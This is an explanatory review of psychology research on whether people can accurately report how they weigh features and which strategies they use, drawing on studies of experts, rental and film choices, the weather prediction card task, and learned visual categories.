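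In another study, Rakow's team described several ways of combining information to mental health practitioners and asked which ones resembled their own way of assessing patients. Many picked methods in which one piece of information determines what to look at next, or in which a good score on one feature cannot make up for a bad score on another. If they were right about themselves, they could not have described their methods accurately on a questionnaire that required a weight for every feature.

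### Experts and their policies

Most of the older research on experts used linear regression. According to Rolison, studies of experts' judgments give little evidence that experts have more than minimal insight into their own judgments. Judges overstated the importance of minor features and understated that of major ones. They named more features than had a significant weight in their judgments, and some were wrong even when researchers asked them to name only the most important one.

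Some of these errors may come from the method. By this measure, Rakow's formula would also seem to include too many features, and the person who cared about kitchens only in large homes would seem to overstate the importance of a minor feature. The method is less likely to explain a wrong answer about the most important feature, unless that feature was closely correlated with another.

Medical training may also lead doctors to misreport which features they used. Rolison reports a suggestion that physicians who listed too many features were naming those their training had taught them should be predictive, unaware that they hadn't used them all. Nisbett and Wilson would expect this kind of error, since the physicians would be consulting a theory of good diagnosis.

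Experts do better when they only have to recognize their weights. In *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, Reilly and Doherty (1992) asked people to pick out their own policy from among those of others, with each policy written as a set of numbers for the usefulness of each feature. Rolison reports that people in such studies succeeded well above chance. They evidently knew something that their ratings had not shown, although Rolison doubts that knowledge people can only recognize has much influence on their judgments.

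When doctors rate how important a piece of information is, they may be reporting how much attention they pay to it. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), 30 British family doctors chose which information to see while making prescribing decisions. Their ratings of how much each item influenced them resembled what they had looked at, but not the weights fitted to their decisions. A doctor who checks every patient's age may sincerely rate age as important, even if it never changes the prescription.

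Psychologists also train volunteers in the laboratory because it is hard to find out how experts acquired their knowledge. A British team ran two experiments in which people learned to predict an outcome from several features, some of them irrelevant. People saw the outcome after each judgment, with 25% random noise added to imitate learning from experience. They then made further judgments without feedback. The team fitted a regression to each person's later judgments and compared the weights with the person's ratings of how relevant each feature was. In a third experiment, the team told people which features were relevant instead of training them.

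The team concluded that people's judgments were influenced by both knowledge they could state and knowledge they could not. On the more complex tasks, people learned little that they could state, yet their explicit beliefs still affected their judgments and made them less accurate. The team thought experts usually show only moderate self-insight because they can state only part of the knowledge they use. This argument depends on the linear equation describing people's judgments well, because ratings and weights can also differ if the equation combines the features in the wrong way.

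Rolison later ran eight experiments with the same kind of task and also found signs of both sorts of knowledge. People who could state more about the task tended to perform better. Deliberate reasoning seemed to help people learn about features that lowered the outcome, but not about features that raised it.

According to one theory, the task determines how much insight people have. Schaefer (2003), in *Metacognition and Decision Making*, explains that tasks with more than five features, strong correlations among them and unpredictable outcomes should encourage intuition, which brings low insight. Tasks with two to four features, weak correlations and predictable outcomes should encourage analysis and high insight. Schaefer points out that researchers sometimes argued in a circle, inferring insight from the consistency of people's judgments without measuring it separately. Correlated features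 and inconsistent judgments also make weights hard to estimate, so people doing an "intuitive" task could appear to lack insight even if they had it.

### A hundred choices between two options

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tried to avoid several of these problems by studying preferences with modern statistical models. Each person made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two real films. A table described each option by nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for homes, or plot, dialogue and cinematography for films. People had to wait seven seconds before each choice. The researchers told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report on it. Those who chose films later had to watch the trailer of one they had picked, so their choices had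 a small consequence.

Afterwards, people rated how much they had cared about each feature, ticked the features they had cared about, and picked the one they had used most. They also said which value of each feature they preferred. To report how they had combined the features, they rated how well descriptions of three shortcuts matched what they had done: choosing by a single feature, giving equal weight to every feature that counts, and considering only which option is better on a feature, not by how much.

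To work out what people had actually done, the team fitted six models to each person's choices. One was the classical additive method, which multiplies each feature's value by a graded weight and adds up the results. The others used one or two of the shortcuts. Each model gives the two options values *V*A and *V*B and turns them into a probability:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*V*A − *V*B)))

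If the values are equal, the probability is one half. *k* measures how consistently the person follows the values. When *k* is large, even a small difference in value nearly always decides the choice. In tests on simulated choosers, the procedure identified the right shortcuts for more than 80–90% of them and recovered their weights almost perfectly.

Of the 1,144 participants in the five studies, 723 made choices and 421 were observers. The table gives the results for those who made choices. Everyone in the first study saw the same pairs of homes, while each person in the second saw a new set.

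| Measure | Homes, same pairs | Homes, new pairs | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Mean correlation of stated and fitted weights | .80 | .86 | .57 |
| Same, without people who used one feature | .75 | .82 | .52 |
| Standardized slope for weights | .65 | .74 | .52 |
| Standardized slope for shortcuts | .22 | .25 | .27 |
| Reported the best-fitting method exactly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

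About half of the people choosing homes used a single feature, compared with 15% of those choosing films. People who used a single feature could score close to 1 just by naming it, but leaving them out lowers the averages only a little. When the team considered only the three features with the largest weights for each person, the mean correlations were still .71 and .80 for homes and .42 for films, so people did not do well merely because they knew which features they had ignored.

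Some of the agreement may require little self-knowledge, because the weights carried a plus or minus sign and almost anyone would guess that traffic counts against a home. The team also excluded about a fifth of the people it recruited, including those who failed too many comprehension questions or gave incoherent answers about which values they preferred. The averages therefore describe fairly attentive people, whose accuracy still ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. People's ratings of how introspective they were did not predict their accuracy.

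*Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) found lower correlations with a similar method. Participants made 14 choices, each among three options with six features, and then divided 100% among the features. For homes, jobs, romantic partners and colleges, the average correlation between stated and fitted weights was about .5.

Morris and colleagues correlated stated importance with fitted weights across the nine features for each person, which shows whether someone knows, for example, that size mattered more to them than the kitchen. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated the correlation across people for each feature, which shows whether those who say commuting time mattered a lot gave it more weight than other people did. Someone could do well on the first measure by knowing what most people want in a home, but this would not help on the second.

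Cash and Oppenheimer also estimated how high their correlations could have been. They simulated people who followed their stated weights exactly, and the average correlations were only .59 to .65, because 14 choices don't determine the weights precisely. The real participants' correlation of .5 is much closer to those values than to a perfect correlation of 1.

In another of their studies, people returned a day or two later to choose among new homes. The weights they had stated on the first day correctly predicted 81.5% of the new choices, almost as many as the 83.6% predicted by weights fitted to their first-day choices. Guessing would get a third right. Both predictions also used the model's estimate of which values each person preferred, and people who want short commutes and good schools will often pick the same home whatever the exact weights.

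### Which features mattered and how people combined them

In the study by Morris and colleagues, only about 40% of people used the classical additive method. Earlier studies that assumed everyone used it would have judged many people's reports against a poorly fitting model.

People were much less accurate about how they combined features than about their weights. The standardized slopes in the table, which measure how closely reports followed the fitted results, were .52 to .74 for weights and .22 to .27 for shortcuts. People who had used a shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as people who had not. Between a third and a half of people described their whole method correctly, compared with about one in six expected from guessing.

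Suppose two people both say, truthfully, that size mattered most to them. One chooses by size alone. The other adds up the features using the weights from the earlier example, 40 for size, 20 for the kitchen and 10 for the street. They choose between two homes. One scores .6 out of 1 for size and 0 for the other two features, and the other scores .5 for size and 1 for the other two. The first person takes the larger home. The second person gives the larger home 24 points and the smaller one 50, and so takes the smaller one. Predicting their choices requires knowing how each person combines the features, as well as which feature matters most to them.

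Part of the difference in accuracy may come from the measurements. Different methods often lead to the same choices. Someone who adds up nine features but gives one a very large weight will choose much like someone who uses that feature alone. The simulations suggest that fitting the models can usually distinguish the methods, but real people may switch between methods or use one that none of the six models describes. The questions also differed in difficulty. Most people can say how much they cared about the kitchen, but to say which method they used, they must first understand an unfamiliar distinction.

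### Observers who saw every choice

Observers in the study by Morris and colleagues saw the decisions they had to explain, unlike those in the experiment by Nisbett and Bellows. Each observer watched all 100 choices of one person, clicked the option that person had chosen, and then answered the same questions about that person's weights and method. The team paid a bonus for accurate answers to the observers but not to the original choosers.

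The choosers were clearly better than the observers at reporting weights. Their average correlations were .80 for homes and .57 for films, compared with about .63 and .32 for the observers. Their advantage in reporting the combination method was smaller and less certain. They were 24–35% more likely than the observers to report exactly the right method, but on another measure of how well the reported method fitted, the difference for films could easily have been due to chance.

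The choosers therefore cannot have relied only on theories everyone shares or on inferences anyone could draw from the choices. As Newell and Shanks note, several studies in the 1980s had already found that people predicted their own responses better than observers did.

Choosers may still have known things about themselves that observers did not, such as how much they had hated living in a small apartment. Morris and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and that observers who were demographically similar to their chooser did no better than others. These results make personal knowledge a less likely explanation but don't rule it out. The choosers had also spent at least seven seconds on each decision and may have remembered which rows of the table they looked for.

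Specialists underestimated how accurate people's stated weights would be. Morris and colleagues described the home study to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average, the scientists expected a correlation of .44 between stated and fitted weights. Only three predicted .80, and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty were furthest off, with an average prediction of .32. For the combination method, the scientists predicted that 36% of people would report all three shortcuts correctly, which was almost exactly the observed result.

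### Why preferences may be easier to report

These results do not carry over directly to learned categories. People choosing a home read a table with labels such as "kitchen quality" and can use the same words in their reports, but people learning to classify striped patches have to find words for what they see. In the rain-or-sunshine task, people given separate questions about each card also had labeled things to rate, which may have helped them.

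Preferences also have a different source from learned classification rules. Someone who hates small homes knows this before the experiment starts and can choose accordingly, whereas a learner has to discover from feedback which features count and may end up reporting a rule they tried and dropped.

Some learners may have no weights to report. In experiments on learning from several features, people tended to rely on remembered examples when the outcome could take only two values, as in most category learning, and relied more on separate knowledge of each feature when the outcome was a number on a scale. Someone who puts a new item in category A because it resembles an earlier one is not adding up features. A regression will still produce weights for this person, but their honest ratings of each feature's importance are unlikely to match those weights well.

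The conditions in the study by Morris and colleagues may also have helped people report their weights accurately. Participants made the same kind of choice a hundred times, which could have pushed them towards simple strategies that are easy to describe, and the instructions told them to watch how they chose. A researcher could separate the effect of learning from that of the labeled table by keeping the table of homes and using feedback to teach people which homes a particular landlord would call desirable. If their reports were still accurate, labeled features would probably explain much of the earlier success.

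## Stated strategies in a card task with uncertain outcomes

In the weather prediction task, people use cards to predict rain or sunshine. They start with no idea what the cards mean and learn from feedback. Researchers who asked participants to name the strategy they had used concluded that people had little insight into it, while others who asked about one card at a time concluded that people's insight was good.

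### Four cards and the weather

Knowlton, Squire and Gluck introduced the task in 1994 to study learning that people are not conscious of. On each trial, a computer shows one, two or three of four cards printed with geometric shapes. The person presses a key to predict sun or rain, then sees what the weather was.

Shohamy, Myers and colleagues (2004), in *Role of the Basal Ganglia in Category Learning*, describe a version of the card task with 200 trials, half of them sunny. The sun shines on 80% of the trials that include the strong sun card, 60% of those with the weak sun card, 40% of those with the weak rain card and 20% of those with the strong rain card. The cards make 14 patterns. When the two sun cards appear together, the sun shines 24 times out of 26. When the strong sun card appears with the strong rain card, sun and rain are equally likely.

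Researchers count an answer as correct if it names the more likely weather for the pattern of cards shown, whatever the weather turns out to be. Even a person who always answers correctly will predict the actual weather on only about 166 of the 200 trials. Someone who looks only at the strong sun card, answering "sun" when it is there and "rain" when it isn't, will predict the actual weather on 160. Feedback therefore gives this person very little reason to look at the other three cards.

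### Matching answers to a strategy

Gluck, Shohamy and Myers (2002), in *How do People Solve the "Weather Prediction" Task?*, described three strategies. A person using the multi-cue strategy considers all the cards and gives the likelier answer for every pattern. A person using a one-cue strategy answers based only on whether one particular card is present. A person using the singleton strategy learns what each card means when it appears alone, and guesses when two or three appear. According to Shohamy and colleagues, perfect use of the multi-cue strategy would produce 100% correct answers, and the singleton strategy up to 64%. A one-cue strategy would produce 90% with a strong card and 67% with a weak one.

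To find out which strategy a person used, the researcher works out how many times someone following each strategy would answer "sun" to each pattern, and compares this with the person's answers:

score = Σ(expected "sun" answers − actual "sun" answers)² / Σ(presentations)²

Both sums run over the patterns. A score of 0 is a perfect match. The researcher assigns the strategy with the lowest score, but only if that score is below 0.1.

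Suppose a person sees four patterns ten times each. The one-cue column is for someone who follows the strong sun card.

| Cards shown | Person's "sun" answers | One-cue | Singleton | Multi-cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong sun | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Weak sun | 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Strong sun, weak rain | 9 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Weak sun, strong rain | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

For the one-cue strategy, the squared differences (1, 9, 1 and 1) add up to 12. The squared presentations add up to 400, so the score is .03. The multi-cue strategy scores .13 and the singleton strategy about .21, so the researcher concludes that this person followed the strong sun card. The one-cue and multi-cue scores differ only because of the weak sun card on its own, which is a conflict item for these two strategies.

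### Why the named strategies did not match

Gluck and colleagues based their strategy models on participants' own descriptions, so at least some people described a strategy clearly enough to model. Shohamy and colleagues report that the three kinds of strategy described the answers of over 98% of the participants, and fewer than 25% appeared to use the multi-cue strategy. But Gluck and colleagues found no correlation between the strategy that described each person's answers and that person's own account. In Kemény's summary, most participants could not report a strategy, and those who did were very unlikely to name the one they had used.

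Some of this mismatch may come from the scoring rather than from a failure of self-knowledge. A person who pressed the keys at random for all 200 trials would score about .08 on average against the singleton strategy, because someone using that strategy also guesses on all but 56 trials. This is below the cutoff, so the researcher would usually conclude that the person used the singleton strategy. If the person truthfully said, "I didn't have a strategy," the researcher would count that as a failure to report one.

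This could affect many people, since the singleton strategy was the most common result early in the task, at about 80–90% according to *Generalized lessons about sequence learning*. Meeter and other researchers pointed out the problem in 2006 and added a category for people with no strategy. In *Probabilistic categorization* (2007), Meeter, Radics and colleagues applied the revised method to 30 students from one of Gluck's experiments. Of the three students whose results they show in detail, one had no recognizable strategy for most of the task.

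People may also use a strategy that isn't on the list. Someone who goes by the strong cards, looks at the weak ones only when there is no strong card, and guesses when the strong cards disagree would score about .01 against the multi-cue strategy, which is an almost perfect match. But if they reported "I looked at the weak cards only when I had to," they would not be describing the multi-cue strategy, which weighs all the cards every time.

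Students also changed strategies during the task. By the end, more than half of the 30 students fitted either the optimal strategy or one of intermediate complexity, although most had started with a simpler one. Some went back from a complex strategy to a simple one. A single score for the whole session mixes these phases, and a student who has to name one strategy may describe only the last.

The number of mismatches therefore overstates how many participants were wrong about themselves, though the size of the overstatement can't be worked out from the scores alone. None of this shows that the participants' reports were accurate.

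### Ratings of each card

In *Insight and strategy in multiple-cue learning*, David Lagnado and his colleagues asked people how well each card predicted the weather and how important it was to their predictions, instead of using the list of strategies. According to Kemény, people answered after each block of trials in one experiment and after every trial in another. They recognized the strong cards very early. They learned about the weak cards later and rated them as less important.

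To estimate how much each card really influenced a person, the team used a rolling regression. This is the regression method used in the research on experts, adapted to answers with only two possible values and applied to a short stretch of trials at a time. The team fitted it to 50 trials, moved along by one trial and fitted it again, to follow how the weights changed. If *p* is the probability that the person answers "sun", the equation is:

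log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄

Each *x* is 1 if that card is present and 0 if it isn't. A card with a positive weight makes a "sun" answer more likely, and one with a negative weight makes "rain" more likely. If a card with a weight of 1.4 appears alone, the odds of a "sun" answer are about four to one. Meeter and colleagues report that people's ratings of the cards resembled the weights fitted to their answers.

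Lagnado's team also argued that the simple strategies might be by-products of gradual learning. Someone who slowly learns a weight for every card could seem to move from one strategy to another without ever having used a strategy. A calculation with the card frequencies of Shohamy and colleagues shows how. Imagine a learner who always adds up the weights of the cards on the screen. Early on, the strong cards have weights of 0.8 and −0.8, and the weak cards 0.1 and −0.1. Later, the weights have grown to 1.5 and −1.5 for the strong cards and 0.3 and −0.3 for the weak ones. If the learner answered 200 trials with each set of weights, the average scores would be:

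| Strategy | Early weights | Later weights |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton | .07 | .10 |
| One-cue (strong card) | .12 | .06 |
| Multi-cue | .12 | .05 |

The learner used the same method throughout and only became more consistent, but the researcher would conclude that the learner switched from the singleton strategy to the multi-cue strategy. If asked to name an early strategy, the learner could not truthfully describe the singleton strategy, but could still say that two of the cards mattered much more than the others.

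Newell and Shanks propose that a test of awareness should cover the information that guides people's behavior. By that standard, asking about strategies is a poor test for a learner who has no strategy. Rakow notes that self-insight studies may not meet this requirement.

### Sudden changes of strategy

A person who learns in small steps should have weights that change smoothly, whereas one who switches rules should show a sudden jump. Meeter and colleagues looked for these jumps in the 30 students' answers. They also tested how well the fitted strategies and the rolling regression predicted each student's next answer from the previous 30.

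The two methods predicted students' answers about equally well, though neither was very accurate. The regression was wrong about 30% of the time. The stated strategies made fewer wrong predictions but gave no prediction on 46% of trials, and counting half of those trials as errors gave the two methods similar error rates. Both methods also worked well for the same students, so the class did not divide into rule users and gradual learners. On the 3% of trials where the methods predicted opposite answers, students followed their stated strategy about two-thirds of the time.

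The weights jumped from one trial to the next more often than in simulations of smooth learning, and the weights of different cards tended to change together, as they would if a student had switched rules. This counts against the idea that the strategies are only by-products. But the simulations assumed that weights change at a constant rate over each stretch of 30 trials, and Meeter and colleagues acknowledge that less even learning might also produce jumps. Some students may well have used rules for part of the task.

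People could rate the cards accurately with either strategy. A student who follows the strong sun card can rate it as very important and the others as unimportant. So can a student who adds up the cards' weights but has so far learned only that card's weight. To name their strategy, they would have to say how they treated several cards at once. People choosing homes and films also did worst at this kind of report.

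### What good ratings leave open

In an experiment published in 2007, Newell, Lagnado and Shanks collected the same ratings from a group that predicted the weather and received feedback, and from a group that saw the cards and the weather together without predicting anything. Kemény reports similar results for both groups, which learned the strong cards first and rated them as more important. Researchers had thought the version with feedback was the one people learned without awareness, so this result suggests that feedback alone does not keep people from knowing what they have learned.

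The second group also shows why ratings can be hard to interpret, because people who had only watched the cards and the weather could still learn what each card meant. Someone who has learned the task well will also tend to weight the cards roughly correctly. If they rate the strong sun card as important, the rating will match their fitted weights, even if they are only describing the card and have never noticed how they decide. A better test would be a learner who gives the weak sun card more influence than the strong one. If that learner rated the weak card higher, the rating would reflect their own rule and not the experimenter's, although they might still have inferred that rule from their answers.

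Kemény notes that patients with amnesia, who have severe difficulty consciously remembering what they have learned, can also say something about how the cards relate to the weather. People without amnesia may sometimes know less than their predictions suggest. Meeter and colleagues describe an experiment in which some people learned the task while doing a second, distracting one. They later predicted the weather as well as people who had learned without distraction, but scored lower on a questionnaire about the task. So how accurately people predict the weather is not a reliable guide to how much they can report.

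### Guess, intuition, memory or rule

A third approach is to ask people what each answer was based on. *Stimulus dependence and developmental differences in Probabilistic Categorization and Sequence Learning* (Kemény, 2012) reports two experiments that did this with university students. After each prediction and its feedback, the students chose one of five descriptions: they had guessed, used intuition, thought they knew the answer, remembered it, or knew the rule. About half of the students were in a control group that saw random weather. In the second experiment, the cards disappeared after a fifth of a second per card.

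Kemény combined the first three descriptions into one class and the last two into another. The analysis included only students who had used both classes in the first 50 trials and again in the last 50, which left 44 of 56 students in the first experiment and 48 of 52 in the second. This requirement excluded, for example, anyone who claimed to remember or know the rule on all of the last 50 trials.

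The table shows how often students gave the likelier answer, depending on how they described it. "Single" combines the one-cue and singleton strategies.

| Students | Guess, intuition or "think" | Memory or rule |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, single | 35% | 89% |
| First experiment, multi-cue | 52% | 91% |
| Second experiment, single | 44% | 90% |
| Second experiment, multi-cue | 50% | 95% |

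Students did no better than chance when they said they were guessing or going by a feeling, but were nearly always correct when they said they remembered or knew the rule. Students whose answers fitted the multi-cue strategy also said they remembered or knew the rule more often than the others. Gluck's team had expected the opposite, because a combination of four cards is harder to put into words than a rule about one. Kemény concluded that people learn the task consciously.

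The timing of the question weakens this conclusion. Students chose their description after seeing whether their prediction had come true, so they could have said "I knew the rule" after a success and "I was guessing" after a failure. Kemény argued that if students had always done this, accuracy would have been about 100% for answers they attributed to memory or a rule and about 0% for the rest, but the results did not show this pattern.

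But accuracy here means choosing the likelier weather, and sometimes the less likely weather came. With Kemény's cards, the likelier weather came on 42 of every 48 trials that had a likelier answer. Suppose a student chooses it 77% of the time, about the average at the end of the first experiment, and claims to have known the answer whenever it matches the weather and to have guessed whenever it doesn't. Of every 100 answers, about 67 would be correct and match the weather, and about 3 would be incorrect but match it by luck, so accuracy would be 96% for the answers the student claimed to know. Of the 30 or so answers that didn't match, about 10 would be correct, so accuracy would be 32% for the claimed guesses. These figures are not far from those in the table.

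The control group doesn't resolve this, because random weather would break the link between a confirmed prediction and a correct answer. Multi-cue students would also have more successes to describe as knowledge. But feedback can't explain everything, since students in the control group also claimed memory or a rule more often as the task went on, although their success rate could not improve. By the last block of the second experiment, they made these claims about as often as they chose the other descriptions. The claims may have been true, because a person can follow a rule even when there is no correct one.

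Kemény asked after the feedback because a delay between cards and feedback can interfere with learning. A researcher could avoid both problems by asking before the feedback on only a few trials. The researcher would also have to ask what the rule was, since the answer "I know the rule" would not be enough to tell whether the student followed one card or four.

Kemény later gave the task to 57 children aged about 7 to 12, this time treating "I think I know the answer" as a separate class. The analysis included only the 32 children who gave all three classes of answer in both the first and last blocks (15 of the 28 who did the real task and 17 of the 29 in the control group). By the last block, the 15 children from the real task were more accurate than chance when they said they thought they knew the answer, remembered it or knew the rule, but not reliably so when they reported guessing or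 intuition.

Four of the 15 children fitted the multi-cue strategy in the second block, and these four beat chance even on answers they attributed to guessing or intuition. They may have known more than they realized, but four children are too few to tell. The scoring adds to the doubt, because Kemény assigned the multi-cue strategy whenever its score was below 0.1, even if another strategy fitted better. A child who used only the strong sun card, answering "sun" when it appeared and "rain" otherwise, would have scored about 0.06 and been placed in the multi-cue group.

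## Stated rules and fitted boundaries in learned visual categories

In the card task, researchers infer a person's strategy by comparing their answers with a short list of candidate strategies. They do much the same when people classify lines or squares that vary smoothly in two features. An influential theory holds that people learn some of these categories in a way they cannot describe. When psychologists at Exeter and Plymouth asked people who had learned such categories what they had done, most described a rule. Either the learners were wrong about what they had done, or the researchers had inferred the wrong strategy from their answers.

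### Fitting a boundary to one person's answers

Suppose squares vary in size and brightness, both on scales from 0 to 100. Each square is a point on a graph, and a way of sorting the squares into A and B is a boundary between two sides. Someone who sorts by size alone has a boundary parallel to the brightness axis. Someone who uses a conjunction rule, such as answering A only if a square is both small and light, has two straight boundaries that cut off a corner. Someone who answers A whenever brightness is higher than size has a diagonal boundary, which is the best one for a typical information-integration category such as Ashby and Crossley's striped patches.

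People do not always give the same answer to the same square, so the method assumes that a square of size *x* looks a little larger or smaller each time, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation *σ*. For a person who calls squares smaller than *c* "A", this gives:

probability of answering A = Φ((*c* − *x*) / *σ*)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is one half at the boundary and approaches 1 for much smaller squares. A computer searches for the values of *c* and *σ* that make the person's answers most probable. It then repeats the search with each of the other boundaries and adds a model of someone who guesses.

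A model with more adjustable numbers has an advantage, because it can bend to fit accidents in the data. Researchers usually correct for this with the Bayesian Information Criterion, or BIC:

BIC = *k* ln *N* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is how many adjustable numbers the model has, *N* is the number of answers, and *L* is the probability of those answers under the best-fitting version of the model. Each person's label is the model with the lowest BIC. A one-feature boundary has two adjustable numbers, a diagonal has three (slope, height and noise), and a conjunction has three or four.

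Suppose a person gives 100 answers, and ln *L* is −40 for a one-feature boundary and −38.5 for a diagonal. The BIC is lower for the one-feature boundary (89.2) than for the diagonal (90.8), so the researcher concludes that the person used one feature, although the diagonal fits slightly better. The Akaike Information Criterion, an older alternative, replaces *k* ln *N* with 2*k*. It is 84 for the one-feature boundary and 83 for the diagonal, so the researcher would now conclude that the same person used the diagonal. If the two boundaries were equally likely to begin with, the BIC difference of 1.6 corresponds to a probability of only about 69% for the one-feature boundary, and reporting only the label omits that uncertainty.

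### COVIS and what people should be able to report

Ashby and three colleagues proposed the theory in 1998 and called it COVIS, for "Competition between Verbal and Implicit Systems". In this theory, the verbal system keeps a rule in working memory, tests it and replaces it if it fails. The implicit system, also called procedural, gradually links regions of the graph, such as the one with the small light squares, to pressing a particular button, and it needs prompt feedback to learn. People begin with rules, and the implicit system takes over if no simple rule works well enough.

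According to COVIS, people have no conscious access to what the procedural system has learned, so they cannot report it. Experimenters cannot see which system is in control, so they infer it from the boundary that best fits a person's answers. They take a one-feature boundary or a conjunction as a sign of the verbal system and a diagonal as a sign of the procedural one. A person whose answers follow a diagonal should therefore be unable to say how they sorted. But COVIS does not predict whether this person, when asked, will write that they don't know or give a rule they did not use.

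### Rules from people with diagonal boundaries

Edmunds, Milton and Wills (2015), in *Feedback can be superior to observational training*, taught 80 people to sort lines that varied in length and tilt. Half learned a category defined by a conjunction, and half learned one defined by a diagonal boundary. After 600 trials, the researchers asked participants whether they had used a strategy and, if so, asked them to describe it in words or pictures.

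In the conjunction group, about 45% of those who reported a strategy described the conjunction. Nobody in the diagonal group described the diagonal, although the coders would have accepted a comparison such as "longer than it was upright" or any statement about overall similarity. The table compares the reports of 35 people in the diagonal group with the boundaries that best fitted their answers.

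| Best-fitting boundary | Reported one feature | Reported a conjunction | Reported both features, unclear how | Reported a diagonal or overall similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 8 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Conjunction | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonal | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Edmunds and colleagues counted all 12 people in the bottom row as reporting rules. Eight of them did so clearly. The other four said they had used both features but didn't say how, and someone who combined length and tilt might say the same.

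People's reports were related to the boundaries that best fitted their answers. Across the two groups, 39 people had a one-feature boundary or a conjunction as their best fit and also clearly reported one or the other. The report matched the fit for 29 of them, compared with about 19 expected by chance. In a second experiment with an easier conjunction, 22 of the 30 people whose answers a conjunction fitted best also described one. Reports and fits disagree mainly when the fitted boundary is a diagonal.

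Edmunds, Wills and Milton (2016), in *Memory for exemplars in category learning*, repeated the comparison with 42 psychology students and grey squares that varied in size and brightness. Half of the students learned categories defined by one feature, and half learned categories separated by a diagonal boundary that depended on both. They trained on 24 squares for 360 trials with feedback, took a memory test, and then sorted 36 squares, including 12 new ones, three times each without feedback. Finally, they wrote instructions so that an imagined participant "could exactly copy your pattern of responding". The students were thus asked to report the rule they had used, whereas if asked how to tell the categories apart, they might have reported the rule they thought was correct.

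The team dropped one student from the one-feature group for scoring below chance. In the diagonal group, a diagonal boundary best fitted the classifications of 10 of the 21 students. A one-feature boundary best fitted those of 6, a conjunction those of 4, and guessing those of 1.

| Report | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | Dark squares are A, light ones B | 4 |
| One feature, then the other | Very small is A, very large is B; in between, light is A and dark is B | 4 |
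| Conjunction | Small and dark is A, everything else B | 3 |
| Two opposite corners | Large and dark is B, small and light is A | 5 |
| Rule with exceptions | Light is A, apart from one medium-sized square | 1 |
| Intuition | Rely on instinct | 0 |
| Other | | 1 |
| No strategy | | 4 |

Most of these students stated a rule about one or two features, and none advised going by instinct. The only student in the experiment who gave that advice had learned a one-feature category, where COVIS would least predict it.

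The reports add up to 22, one more than the number of students. The paper describes the 10 students with diagonal boundaries as the majority of the group, but they are 48% of it. This matters because the authors say that COVIS researchers would accept the group as procedural learners if most of them used the diagonal. The paper gives only group totals, so a reader cannot look up what those 10 students wrote. But at most five reports in the group did not state a rule, so at least five of the 10 students must have stated one.

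The memory test was meant to provide separate evidence that the diagonal group had learned consciously, but that evidence is weak. These students recognized the training squares only slightly better than the one-feature group, averaging 0.01 compared with 0.00 on a scale where 0 is chance.

### Wrong reports or wrong boundaries

The students may have confabulated rules, since Edmunds and colleagues asked them for instructions, which are hard to write if you classified by feel. COVIS also suggests that if learners start with rules and move on to procedural learning, they may remember a rule they tried in the first hundred trials and report it as the one they used throughout.

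Alternatively, the students may have been right and the diagonal label wrong. Several of the rules they stated produce answers that look diagonal. Suppose the squares are spread evenly over the graph and the correct boundary is the diagonal where size equals brightness, so a square is A if its brightness number is higher than its size number. The table shows how often three verbal rules would give the same answer as this boundary, with the best possible cutoffs.

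| Rule | Agreement with the diagonal |
|---|---|
| A if brightness is above 50 | 75% |
| A if size is below 67 and brightness is above 33 | 83% |
| A if size is below 25, B if above 75; in between, A if brightness is above 50 | 88% |

Someone who follows the last rule, which has the form four students described, agrees with the diagonal on 88% of the squares and with any boundary on one feature on at most about 75%. If those are the only two candidates, the diagonal will fit that person's answers better. The students in the diagonal group averaged 78% correct in the final test. The figures in the table are only a guide because the real squares were not spread evenly, but a score of 78% does not require more than a decent verbal rule.

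*Due process in dual process* (Edmunds, Milton and Wills, 2017) points out that reports, fitted boundaries and brain scans are all indirect evidence of what a person did. Checking one against another means assuming that one is correct. As with fitted weights, a mismatch alone does not show which is wrong. Researchers have tried to find out which is wrong by giving the fitting method a harder test.

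### Lines that separate the rules

In *Identifying Strategy Use in Category Learning Tasks*, Donkin, Newell and colleagues (2014) taught 62 students to sort lines into four categories. Roughly, A lines were short, C lines long, B lines steep and D lines nearly flat. The best boundaries between the categories were two crossing diagonals. COVIS researchers had often used these categories to study procedural learning.

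A student could also do well with the verbal rule that short lines are A, long lines are C, steep lines are B and flat lines are D. This rule gives two answers for a line that is both short and steep, but the usual training set contains hardly any such lines. Donkin and colleagues therefore showed the students 125 new lines after 400 training trials, without corrective feedback. They chose these conflict items from the corners and the center of the graph, where the candidate strategies differ.

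A student who compares each line with a typical member of each category should shift gradually from A to B across the short, steep corner. Some students instead mixed A and B haphazardly throughout the corner, but used no other categories. Someone would answer this way if they had two rules that disagreed and had to guess between them.

Donkin and colleagues also compared more models than earlier studies, which had usually compared one diagonal model with two rules. They used 14 rule models, 12 models that integrate the features, and one model of guessing. The table shows for how many of the 62 students a rule model fitted better than an integration model.

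| Lines analyzed | Usual short list of models | Full list of models |
|---|---|---|
| Training lines only | 9 | 13 |
| Training and new lines | 5 | 21 |

Neither change was enough alone. With the short list, adding the conflict items even lowered the number of students identified as rule users, because the list did not include the rules they were following. Either of the two standard rules gave the best fit for only one student's answers.

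Donkin and colleagues conclude that standard practice would identify 89% of the students as integrators, compared with 48% under their own analysis. Part of this drop comes from a stricter standard, since the 48% includes only the 30 students whose probability of integration was above 0.9. Another 18 clearly used rules, and 14 could not be classified with confidence. If every student gets the label that fits better, as in the usual analysis, 40 of the 62 (65%) are integrators. The result also depends on how the analysis penalizes model complexity. The team based its main results on the BIC because it was less favorable to their argument. With the Akaike criterion, 34 students were clear rule users and only 18 were clear integrators.

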